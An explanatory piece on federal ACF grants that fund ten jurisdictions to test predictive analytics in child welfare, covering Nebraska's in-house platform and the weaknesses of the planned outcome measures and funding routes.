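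The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) chose 10 jurisdictions from 21 applications to test predictive analytics in child welfare, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each was to receive about $600,000 for a three-year project starting on 30 September 2026. Some plan to use models to prioritise hotline calls, and others to work on foster placements or paperwork. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making".

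According to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026), the state plans a statewide platform that its own staff will build and maintain, along with a governance framework, training and an evaluation. Building the tool in-house should make the model easier to explain and correct, if the state can keep its analysts. If Nebraska introduced the platform in randomly chosen offices first, it could also learn, at little extra cost, whether the platform made children safer.

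ACF intends to track the projects alongside data from A Home for Every Child. The ratio of foster homes to children could improve because agencies recruited more foster parents or removed fewer children, so the ratio can't show whether a screening score protected anyone. Adams also told StateScoop that any state can already claim federal money to cover half of certain predictive modelling costs. States that pay for a tool this way don't take on the grant's duties to evaluate it and share the results.
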